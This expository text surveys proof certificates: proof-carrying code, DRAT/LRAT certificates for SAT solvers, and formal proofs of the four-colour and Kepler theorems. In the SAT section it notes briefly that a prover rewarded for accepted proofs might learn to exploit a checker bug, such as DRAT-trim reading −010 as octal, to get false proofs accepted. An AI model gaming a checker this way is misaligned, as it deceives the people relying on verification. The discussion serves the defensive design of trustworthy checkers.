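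The other 1,865 lines are harder to test. A second checker, which the de Bruijn criterion calls for, guards against mistakes in the C program. But if the description of a Sparc instruction is wrong, both checkers will accept a proof that applies to the mistaken description rather than the real processor. Appel and colleagues had an independent checker for the proofs but no independent version of the description. They suggested testing the description by deriving a simulator from it and comparing the simulator with a real machine.

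### Short proofs and small checkers

The early proofs were long mainly because they were repetitive. Necula (2001), in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, observed that proofs of type safety for Java programs could be very large even though they contained little mathematics. In a fully explicit proof, each use of implication elimination has to state X and Y in addition to proving "X implies Y" and X. A checker usually doesn't need X and Y written out, because it can infer them from the context. Necula devised a format that omits much of this repetition, which reduced the proofs to about four times the size of the program.

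With S. P. Rahul, Necula then replaced the proof with a hint. The host searches for a proof itself with a simple program, and the sender supplies a string of bits to guide the search. Two bits are enough to pick the right rule when four could apply, and none are needed when only one could. The host could in principle search without help, but that might take far too long. Nobody has to trust the bits, because wrong ones only make the search fail.

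Necula reported that the hints were 15 per cent of the size of the machine code and that the method worked for Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. Wu and colleagues give a similar figure for the hints, about one-eighth, but call it somewhat misleading because it leaves out a Java class file describing the types of every method, which the sender also had to supply.

Hints make the certificate smaller by having the checker do more work. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2002) wrote in an earlier version of *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that a "smarter" checker is also larger and more likely to contain bugs. Their own design instead produced large proofs. In the first foundational prototype, a safety proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program, which made it impractical.

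Wu and colleagues wanted both short proofs and a small trusted base. In their system, the sender supplies a set of rules for checking programs and a proof that each rule is sound. The host checks these proofs once and can then apply the rules to any number of programs, with a short hint for each.

They illustrate this with a toy language in which a program counts as safe if its result is even. One program sets x to 4, sets y to x + 8 and returns x + y. The sender supplies rules such as "even plus even is even" and "odd plus even is odd", and proves them from the definition of addition. The hint for this program is that x and y are both even. The host applies the rules, confirms the hint and concludes that the result is even, without receiving a full proof about this program. If the sender tried to include the rule "odd plus even is even", the host would reject it at the first stage because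 it would have no proof.

For real Sparc programs, the rules took up 3,500 lines, and the definitions and proofs behind them took up about 100,000. The host would need to recheck them only after a substantial change to the compiler. The trusted base grew by 366 lines, to about 3,000. Checking a program of 1,816 instructions took 2.19 seconds, which is slow for such a small program but perhaps acceptable for a check the host runs once.

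The hints were short only compared with the earlier proofs. They took about 30 symbols for each machine instruction, while the instruction itself took two. Wu and colleagues expected that adding Necula's bit strings would make their hints as small as his, but would require about 500 more trusted lines. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, Necula and Schneck (2003) reached a similar design from a different starting point. They let the sender provide most of the verifier and trusted only a small part of it.

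### Limited use and later influence

Necula and Lee won the best-paper award at the 1996 conference, but few systems went on to use proof-carrying code directly, probably in large part because the proofs are difficult to produce. Necula and Lee had named this from the start as one of the most serious obstacles. Their later paper, *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, describes a system that compiles a type-safe subset of C and automatically produces either a safety proof or a counterexample.

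But a proof of type safety only confirms that the compiled program preserves a guarantee of the source language, and hosts had simpler ways to get most of that assurance. Java's own verifier checked types before running a program, and a vendor's signature was easier to produce and probably faster to check than a proof. A proof would have been more valuable for properties that these methods can't establish, such as that a program always releases the locks it takes, but those properties were also the hardest to prove automatically. The foundational version also needed a great deal of new theory, and Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, records that it took from 1999 to 2005 to complete all the parts.

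Weaker forms of the idea were more successful. A textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, counts the Java verifier as one, because it relies on type declarations that come with the untrusted program. One Sun version, the KVM, also required programs to include loop invariants, which made checking simpler and faster. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a service for checking compiled programs in which untrusted parties produce claims about the code and a small trusted part validates them. Some formats for language-model output are also called "proof-carrying", a name borrowed from this work. The theory that the Princeton group developed to prove its typing rules now underlies Iris and VST, two systems for proving programs correct.

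Condition generators are still in use, and users still have to trust them. The verifier built into the programming language Dafny has one. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan note that people have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. They build a replacement condition generator and compiler for part of the language and prove both correct.

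### The receiver must fix the property

The sender in these systems can supply the program, the proof, the hints, the typing rules and even most of the verifier, but can't choose what counts as safe. So the host in the original design computes the formula from the code instead of accepting one that comes with the proof. Appel and colleagues require the same of any proof checker, and Peano Lab meets this requirement by keeping its own copy of the original statement.

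Necula and Lee considered letting the sender propose a new safety policy, but the host would accept it only after establishing that it implied the host's own basic notion of safety. Similarly, the sender in the toy language may define "even" however it likes in its rules, but it must then prove that any program that passes those rules is safe by the host's definition.

A host can fix the safety property in advance and still choose the wrong one. The packet-filter policy covers only memory and termination, so a filter that accepts the wrong packets can still have a valid proof. A host might also publish guarantees that contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a sender could then prove any program safe. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) shows how to ensure that policies are consistent.

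An AI model that writes a program, a specification and a proof is in the position of the sender. If someone asks it for a program to sort a list, it might prove only that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the person also needs to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A model can help draft such requirements, but the people who will rely on the program should decide on them, and the checker should test the proof against their version.

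## Certificates from SAT solvers: long proofs or clever checkers

A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and software, and mathematicians use them for problems with a finite but enormous number of cases. Each condition is a clause, which joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or not b". The solver either finds values for the variables that make every clause true or reports that none exist.

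A solution is its own certificate. For example, *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives five lists that together contain every whole number from 1 to 207 exactly once, with no list containing two different numbers and their sum. This disproves a conjecture from the 1950s that such lists can't go beyond 196. A checker only has to check 10,609 pairs of numbers, and it doesn't matter how the search found the lists.

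The certificate for an answer of "no solution" has to be a proof, because the checker has no solution to test and can't try every combination of values. A formula with 300 variables has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The solver rules out nearly all of them by reasoning, so a bug can make it rule out one that works. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that clasp, a widely used solver of a related kind, answered "no solution" to a problem that had two solutions.

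### Four clauses and a contradiction

Consider these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

There are four ways to assign values to a and b, and each clause rules out one of them, so there is no solution. A solver proves this by adding clauses that follow from the ones it already has, until it reaches the empty clause, which has no parts and so can't be true. The shortest version of the proof is a bare list of two clauses:

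5. a
6. (the empty clause)

To check clause 5, the checker assumes a is false and looks for a contradiction. It searches the list for a clause with only one way left to be true. Clause 1 now requires b to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no way to be true, so a can't be false. Clause 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and clause 4 fails. Following forced values like this is called unit propagation.

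The same proof with hints names the clauses to use, in order:

5. a (use 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (use 5, 3, 4)

The checker no longer has to search for the next clause. It goes straight to clause 1, confirms that only b is left, then goes to clause 2 and finds nothing left. The order matters because if the second hint were "3, 5, 4", the checker would reach clause 3 before a had a value, find two literals that could still be true, and reject the step. Bad hints can't make the checker accept a bad proof, though they can make it reject a good one.

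With four clauses this saves almost nothing. But in a real proof, a single step may depend on thousands of forced values, and scanning the whole formula for each one would be very slow, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016). Fast checkers avoid the scans with an elaborate system of pointers into the clauses, but the search still often takes a long time.

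### DRAT and LRAT

Two file formats correspond to the two versions of the proof. DRAT, which SAT competitions already required by 2016, stores the bare list. Its designers wanted to make it as easy as possible for solvers to produce. LRAT, which Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced that year, adds a number for each clause and the hints. Both formats write a and b as 1 and 2, use a minus sign for "not", and end each list with a 0:

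| Step | DRAT line | LRAT line |
|---|---|---|
| Add "a" | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

The first LRAT line means that clause 5 is "a" and follows from clauses 1 and 2. Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory and time. Deletions need no checking, because removing a condition can't create a contradiction.

The "RAT" in both names refers to a rule that lets a solver add a clause that need not follow logically from the existing ones. The clause may rule out some solutions, provided that it can't rule out all of them. This is useful for arguments from symmetry. For example, if a problem asks to divide numbers into two interchangeable groups, the solver can choose which group the number 2,520 goes into.

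To use the rule, the solver picks one part of the new clause, say x. For every existing clause that contains "not x", the checker joins the rest of that clause to the new clause and confirms by unit propagation that the result follows. If a solution to the existing clauses violates the new clause, changing x to true satisfies the new clause and keeps the existing ones satisfied, because every clause that contains "not x" has some other part that is true.

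Writing hints would have slowed the solvers of 2016 considerably, so another program, DRAT-trim, added them afterwards. DRAT-trim, a checker that nobody had proved correct, read the DRAT file, did all the searching and wrote an LRAT file, which a second checker then checked. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that DRAT-trim might even turn an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT one. That would do no harm, since only the LRAT proof has to be correct.

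The second checker could be verified, meaning it has a formal proof that it accepts only formulas without solutions. Earlier verified checkers were too slow for large proofs because the pointer systems that make searching fast are hard to reproduce in the languages of proof assistants. Hints make those systems unnecessary. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives a complete checker in 25 lines of Python. It reads GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT that has hints but not the RAT rule.

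A version in C that used the hints checked 280 proofs in 14 minutes, whereas DRAT-trim took 30 hours to check them without hints. But DRAT-trim first had to run for more than 30 hours to produce the hints, so a fairer comparison includes that time. Adding the hints and then checking them with a program verified in Coq (now Rocq) took 2.8 times as long as running DRAT-trim alone, on the 260 proofs that the verified checker finished within its time limit. It finished the other 20 only when the researchers replaced its verified code for handling sets with the programming language's own, which they then had to trust.

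An LRAT checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2 came much closer to the speed of ordinary software. It confirmed a proof with 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as DRAT-trim had checked and converted it.

### Two hundred terabytes, then two petabytes

That proof was one part of a much larger one, presented in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016). The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, which is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The larger proof shows that they cannot, because the division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

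The last step is easy to follow. Every successful division of the first 7,824 numbers has 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But nobody knows a short reason why those four numbers must be grouped this way. The solver established the result by splitting the problem into a million cases, which took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores.

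The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it to 14 terabytes, still too much to distribute, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that lists only how to split the problem into cases. With this file, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. The file is thousands of times smaller than the proof because the recipient has to repeat much of the solver's work. By August 2026 the link to the file was dead, as Szeider (2026) notes in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*.

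A year later, *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved a century-old problem from the mathematician Issai Schur. The problem is how far you can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours before some a, b and a + b must all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours the answer is 4, and the proof fits in a few lines. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours the answer is 160, and the solver derived about 11 trillion clauses to show that 161 is impossible, compared with 17 million lines in the Riemann proof.

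| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at the first split | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| Solving (processor years) | 4 | 14 |
| Proof without hints | 175 TB | 880 TB, compressed |
| Proof with hints | 389 TB | 2,180 TB, compressed |
| Adding hints (processor years) | 2.4 | 20.5 |
| Verified checking (processor years) | 7.1 | 15.6 |

The sizes for the Pythagorean proof come from a second version that Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp generated for their own checker. Hints roughly doubled its length. Hints lengthened the Schur proof by more than it appears from the table, because LRAT files compress better than DRAT files. Based on Heule's compression rates, the uncompressed Schur proof was roughly 2 petabytes without hints and 7 petabytes with them.

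The original Pythagorean team had checked their proof only with unverified software. The Coq-verified checker then confirmed all one million cases and showed that together they covered every possibility. It couldn't check the initial simplification of the formula, which needs the RAT rule. Two months later, the LRAT checkers could check that step too. For Schur number five, the ACL2-verified checker checked the entire proof.

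Neither project verified the program that translated the mathematical question into clauses. A mistake there would have produced a valid proof about the wrong formula. Both programs are short enough for a sceptic to read, at 19 lines of C for the triples and about a dozen for Schur's problem. Heule also used standard Unix tools to compare and join the pieces of the proof, so those tools must be trusted too.

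### Checking while the solver runs

Solvers can now write the hints themselves. CaDiCaL, a leading solver, can produce LRAT directly, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking its proofs now takes less time than finding them. A checker can therefore read the proof while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store it. *Happy Ending* (2024) used this method to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside.

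The drawback is that the certificate is gone afterwards. The first run leaves only a program's report that the check succeeded, so a sceptic has to run the solver again. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, also discards the certificate, but it leaves a theorem in Lean that other proofs can use. The user can also define in Lean how the mathematical question is translated into clauses and prove the translation correct, so that the final theorem is about the question rather than the formula.

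One of these theorems is that every red and blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 contains either 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. At least one colouring of the numbers from 1 to 311 contains neither. The solver wrote 25.9 terabytes of certificates for this result, and the tool kept none of them. Solving took 4,045 processor hours and checking took 1,087. On a smaller certificate, producing a Lean theorem took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker needed to report only whether the certificate was valid.

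Szeider also streamed 174 terabytes of certificates for the hexagon problem into Lean without a failure, but doesn't claim to have proved the theorem. Lean's kernel accepts the result of each check as an axiom instead of repeating the check. An early version of the tool used the same name for the input of every check, so many of the axioms contradicted one another, and a theorem that depends on all of them is worthless. Newer versions give each input its own name, but fixing the hexagon result would mean solving the problem again.

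Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write verified checkers for several kinds of solver. People reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. Verified checkers used to be much slower than unverified ones, but on large LRAT proofs the agents' checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one when each used a single processor thread. When the agents' checker used eight threads, it took 38 per cent of the unverified checker's time.

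The project also found false proofs that established checkers accept. lrat-check accepts the empty clause with no hints, so any formula could be "proved" unsatisfiable. DRAT-trim reads −010 as −8 because C treats a number with a leading zero as base 8. This is enough to make it accept a false proof. A solver is unlikely to write −010 by accident, but a prover rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to do so.

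Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, had a different fault. Its input can include temporary assumptions and commands to withdraw them later, but Sundance ignored those commands. It then reported a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption and supplied a proof. Philipp's LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the formula Sundance had constructed. For this kind of input, Philipp therefore has the checker read the original problem directly, just as the host in proof-carrying code computes its own safety condition.

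### Stronger rules make shorter proofs

The length of a proof depends heavily on which rules the checker allows. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that you can't put n + 1 pigeons into n holes with at most one in each. This is obvious to people, yet one of Szeider's test certificates, for ten pigeons and nine holes, is 63 megabytes.

The basic rule behind such certificates is resolution, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In the earlier example, it derives clause 5 from clauses 1 and 2. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with n, a theorem that *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) restates and builds on. Unit propagation doesn't avoid this growth, because it amounts to a series of resolution steps.

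Extended resolution is resolution plus the ability to introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable that means "p and q". *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) describes how Stephen Cook used this to find a short proof of the principle. Suppose that ten pigeons fit into nine holes. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the last pigeon left. Now nine pigeons fit into eight holes. The new variables describe this arrangement, and the argument repeats until two pigeons have to share one hole. The number of clauses in Cook's proof grows only as n⁴, and the 2022 paper constructs DRAT proofs that grow as n³.

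DRAT is about as powerful as extended resolution, so the 63 megabytes aren't due to the format. The proof is that long because the solver didn't introduce any abbreviations. Useful abbreviations are hard to find, and a short proof helps only if the prover can find it.

Another approach is to have the checker do arithmetic. If each of ten pigeons has at least one hole, there are at least 10 pigeon-hole pairings. If each of the nine holes has at most one pigeon, there are at most 9. Adding up the conditions therefore gives a contradiction. Pseudo-Boolean proofs, which combine inequalities in this way, have verified checkers too. *PBLean* (2026) describes one that produces Lean theorems. That checker takes about 200 seconds on a problem that CakePB, a standalone verified checker, handles in under a second.

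No known system gives short proofs of everything. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) studies a version of resolution that can also reason about whether sums are odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, Braun proved that this system still needs nearly exponentially many lines to prove a form of the pigeonhole principle that writes the holes' numbers in binary.

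For stronger mathematical theories, the savings can exceed any computable bound. Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, compares arithmetic with a stronger system that can also reason about sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are statements provable in both systems whose shortest proof in arithmetic is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger system.

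One source of such savings is that a stronger theory can often prove that a weaker one is free of contradictions. The stronger theory can then prove in a few lines that the weaker one has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a trillion symbols, or any other length. The weaker theory can prove each of these statements too, but its proofs become extremely long as that length grows.

In return, the sceptic must accept stronger rules or axioms. Even a small addition can be risky outside the setting it was designed for. For example, the RAT rule is safe for plain clauses but can lead to false conclusions if the solver also reasons about numbers, so Philipp's format for those solvers omits it.

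### Letting the checker fill the gaps

A proof can also be shorter if the checker works out some of it. *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, by Chihani, Miller and Renaud, describes the "Poincaré principle" that a proof shouldn't include the steps of a computation. The checker can repeat the computation instead, but then whatever runs it becomes part of the trusted base.

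Lean can check SAT certificates in both ways. One command turns every line of the certificate into steps for the kernel, so the sceptic needs to trust only the kernel, but the command ran out of memory on the 63-megabyte pigeonhole certificate. Szeider's tool instead proves once that a checking program is sound, runs that program as compiled code and gives Lean a one-step proof. It took about three seconds of processor time on the same certificate, but the sceptic must also trust Lean's compiler.

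Dale Miller, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, developed a general framework in which provers can decide how much detail to include in a certificate. In *Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic*, Chihani, Miller and Renaud divide the checker into a small kernel and two kinds of helper program. "Experts" extract information from the certificate when the kernel has to make a choice, and "clerks" keep records. Each proof format needs its own experts and clerks, but the kernel stays the same.

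Suppose a proof uses the fact that every number x is less than x + 1 to conclude that 7 is less than 7 + 1. A detailed certificate states that x is 7, and the expert passes this on. A shorter certificate omits the value, and the checker finds it by comparing the two formulas. This comparison is quick, but if a certificate doesn't specify which of many earlier facts to use, the checker may have to try them one by one, and if it omits everything, the checker has to find the whole proof.

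The kernel applies every step itself, so a badly written expert or clerk can't make it accept a false theorem. Checkers, the 98-line program in the earlier comparison of kernels, follows this design. It leaves matching and searching to λProlog, so a sceptic also has to trust λProlog's implementation, which is much larger. In each of these cases, a shorter certificate gives the checker more work or the sceptic more to trust.

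### A helper that nobody has to trust

LRAT avoids this by leaving the search to a third program, DRAT-trim. The solver can then write a short proof, and the final checker needs neither the solver's techniques nor DRAT-trim's pointers. The bit strings that Necula sent with compiled code also guided a search, but their purpose was to shorten the proof, whereas LRAT makes the proof longer to keep the checker simple.

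Pseudo-Boolean proofs now work this way too. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions for building a solver that writes brief proof steps. VeriPB expands these into explicit steps with ordered hints, and CakePB checks the result. A "no solution" answer counts only if both programs accept the proof.

A similar arrangement could make a language model's reasoning easier to check. A strong model could write a short argument that leaves out obvious steps, and a second model could expand it until every step lists the earlier steps it depends on. A simple checker would then check each step. The second model could be as large and unreliable as DRAT-trim, or even dishonest, because a false expansion would fail the check. The only risk is that it might fail to expand a correct argument. But this only works if a program can check each step exactly, and the person who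 asked the question must still specify the claim to be proved.

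## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs that referees could not finish checking

The twentieth-century computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture each consisted of a long text and the programs behind a huge calculation. Neither came with a certificate that a program could check step by step, like those a SAT solver can supply, so other mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the text and the calculation.

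### Colouring maps with a computer

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring a map of England's counties, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later.

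Later proofs build on Kempe's idea, which Gonthier explains in his 2008 article *Formal Proof*. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest one. We can assume that exactly three regions meet at each corner. The regions then have slightly fewer than six sides on average, so at least one has five or fewer. If it is a triangle, erasing one side merges it with a neighbour and gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. When the side is put back, the triangle has only three neighbours, which leaves a colour free, so the original map didn't need five colours. A similar argument works for a square. For a pentagon, Kempe tried to free a colour by swapping two colours throughout a connected group of regions and then making a second swap elsewhere, but the first swap can spoil the second.

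The later proofs replace the pentagon with larger clusters of regions, called configurations. They have to show that the smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration on a certain list, and that it can't contain any of them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did this with more than 1,400 configurations. A computer worked through about a billion cases, and some 10,000 cases were analysed by hand.

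Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it didn't explain why the theorem was true. Others worried about mistakes in both the manual analysis and the programs, which were written in assembly language. *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) calls the proof "not checkable by a human". Running the programs again would have added little because, as Gonthier points out, it would repeat any programming mistakes.

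Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof of the four-colour theorem, gave up and found a simpler one, which they completed in 1995. It has 633 configurations and uses less than 3,000 lines of code. But 137 of the configurations still require about 20 million cases each, so readers had to trust the programs.

### Gonthier's proof in Coq

In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to prove part of this code correct in Coq. He succeeded, but it was still unclear whether the property he had proved was the one the theorem needed. He decided that the only solution was to formalize the entire theorem, and finished in 2005.

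Writing out 20 million cases as separate proof steps would have been impractical, so Gonthier's proof, like Szeider's SAT tool, relies on a program that was proved correct once. Gonthier's program tests a configuration. Coq's kernel runs it on each configuration and keeps no record of the run, so to check the result independently, one needs another checker that can repeat the computation in a reasonable time.

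A sceptic can now ignore the original programs but has to trust Coq, which is also a program. Gonthier answers that people can judge a proof checker by experience, because it runs on many different inputs. The four-colour programs were used for only one task, so a mistake in them could have gone unnoticed.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

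The proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its neighbours. It describes each cluster that could be part of a counterexample by a graph (a network of points and lines), and a computer lists all such graphs. The original list had more than 5,000. Other programs then rule out these graphs, using about 100,000 systems of linear inequalities and about a thousand harder, nonlinear ones. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports more than 50,000 lines of Hales's code and another 137,000 of Ferguson's, although much of Ferguson's is repetition. Even with Hales's system of labels, some calculations are hard to find in the code.

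Twelve referees reviewed the proof, mostly in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that they eventually "became exhausted and quit". Popular accounts say they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. According to the foreword to the published proof, they checked specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case tested", which gave them "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right. But they didn't check everything. For example, they gave only a "passing glance" to the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the graphs, where an omission could have hidden a counterexample.

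Nobody had identified a step in the Kepler proof that seemed wrong, whereas critics later identified one in a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The *Annals of Mathematics* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy that referees need not check the computer part of a proof line by line.

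### Flyspeck: five hours for the text, 5,000 for the inequalities

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, partly out of frustration with the referees. It took about 20 work-years and finished in 2014. Its proof scripts have about half a million lines. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work, as Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

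| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | What it covers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | HOL Light | the mathematical text | about 5 hours |
| Graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Linear inequalities | HOL Light | 43,078 systems | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | over 23,000, after splitting | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Short certificates can show that the linear systems have no solution. Suppose the conditions on a cluster include x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with y turns the first condition into x + y ≤ 3, and x ≥ 2 implies y ≥ 4. Adding x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4 gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3, so no such cluster exists. In the real systems, an ordinary program finds a multiplier for each inequality. HOL Light only has to multiply and add the inequalities to check the contradiction, so nobody needs to trust that program.

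The nonlinear inequalities took longer because the checker has to cover every point in a continuous range. One of the paper's examples is the function x − arctan x, for x between 1 and 2. The arctangent runs from about 0.79 to 1.11, so the difference must be at least 1 − 1.11, or −0.11. This bound is too weak to show that the difference is positive. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives bounds of about 0.02 for the first half and 0.39 for the second, so the difference is positive throughout. Some of the inequalities in the proof have six variables and need a great many splits. Flyspeck used better approximations to reduce the number, but HOL Light also had to do every piece of arithmetic by the rules of logic. An ordinary program could check the same inequalities in about 10 hours, so the formal check took roughly 500 times as long. Unlike in proof-carrying code, where checking a proof took far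 less work than finding it, the formal check here took much more computation than the original calculation. It did mean that nobody had to trust the code behind that calculation.

The theorem is short. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that any sphere of radius r ≥ 1 around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Each ball has 1/r³ of the sphere's volume, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error of c/r, which approaches zero as r grows. To help readers check that the theorem is stated correctly, Hales and colleagues prove in HOL Light that π, square roots and distances have the expected properties.

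HOL Light assumes the result about graphs, whose statement was translated from Isabelle by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". It involves no mathematical reasoning, but if it were wrong, both proof assistants could accept their parts of the proof and the theorem would still be unproved.

### The errors that formalization found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. A list from 2009 includes a misplaced decimal point (0.2274 for 0.02274) and a constant whose definition was accidentally left out of the published version.

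The most serious error was a gap in the part of the proof called the main estimate. The original proof assumed "without loss of generality" that certain regions were simple polygons, but its argument for excluding other regions, such as those with holes, was incomplete. The repair took about 13 pages and saved the result. Hales's team found the gap before a computer had checked that part, because they had to spell out every step when writing the blueprint, a more detailed version of the proof for people to formalize.

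The formalization also exposed a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. By luck, the original calculation never ran the faulty code, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint.

Hales had rewritten much of the 1998 proof, using a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and Flyspeck checked the new version. So none of this proves that the 1998 proof was sound apart from these errors. Some of the hundreds of errors may not have been in the 1998 proof, so we can't infer from their number how many the referees missed.

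### Does a proof need readers?

Three years after Appel and Haken's proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification of computer programs was bound to fail. They based their argument on how mathematicians come to believe theorems.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If it survives, readers put it in their own words, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and each of these steps makes an error more likely to be found. The paper argues that formal verifications can't go through this process because they are so long and dull that "nobody is ever going to read" them. People therefore have to accept them "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or reject them.

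The journal printed replies that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a "general election" can't decide which. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers. Programmers don't read the machine code a compiler produces, but they trust it because they trust the compiler. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification was as effective as ordinary testing.

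The referees gave up on a long, tedious proof, much as De Millo and colleagues would have predicted, so the Kepler case supports part of their argument. But the 1998 proof was informal, so their standard would also have been a reason to reject it, along with the proof of any other theorem that cannot be proved briefly. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, point out that such theorems must exist, because in any given logical system there is no general limit on how long a proof may need to be relative to the statement it proves.

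De Millo and colleagues also thought it "a silly waste of resources" to insist on the formal detail behind phrases such as "without loss of generality". That was a reasonable view of most mathematics in 1979, but the main gap in the Kepler proof was in detail that such a phrase left out.

Mathematicians have also reused parts of these formal proofs. Gonthier represented maps by hypermaps, sets of points with three rules for moving between them, so that the proof wouldn't depend on pictures. Hales then rewrote the Kepler proof to use hypermaps too. One inequality from the new proof has since helped settle two other conjectures in geometry. People can reuse definitions and results like these without reading the half million lines that support them.

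One of their objections still stands, and Maurer agreed with it. No proof can show that a formal specification is what the users wanted. Likewise, people still have to read Flyspeck's final statement and definitions to check that they express the Kepler conjecture, though this is a much smaller job than the one the referees could not finish.

The argument over the paper's tone has also lasted. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton reports that Harry Lewis of Harvard was including the paper in a collection of classic papers, and that a colleague of Lewis had accused it of polemical overreach.

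### From 20 work-years to two weeks

For a long time, the best practical objection to formal proof was the labour it took, but that has changed quickly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists autoformalization projects, in which AI read ordinary mathematics and wrote the formal version. In September 2025 a system from the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban, who had earlier rechecked Flyspeck, reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks.

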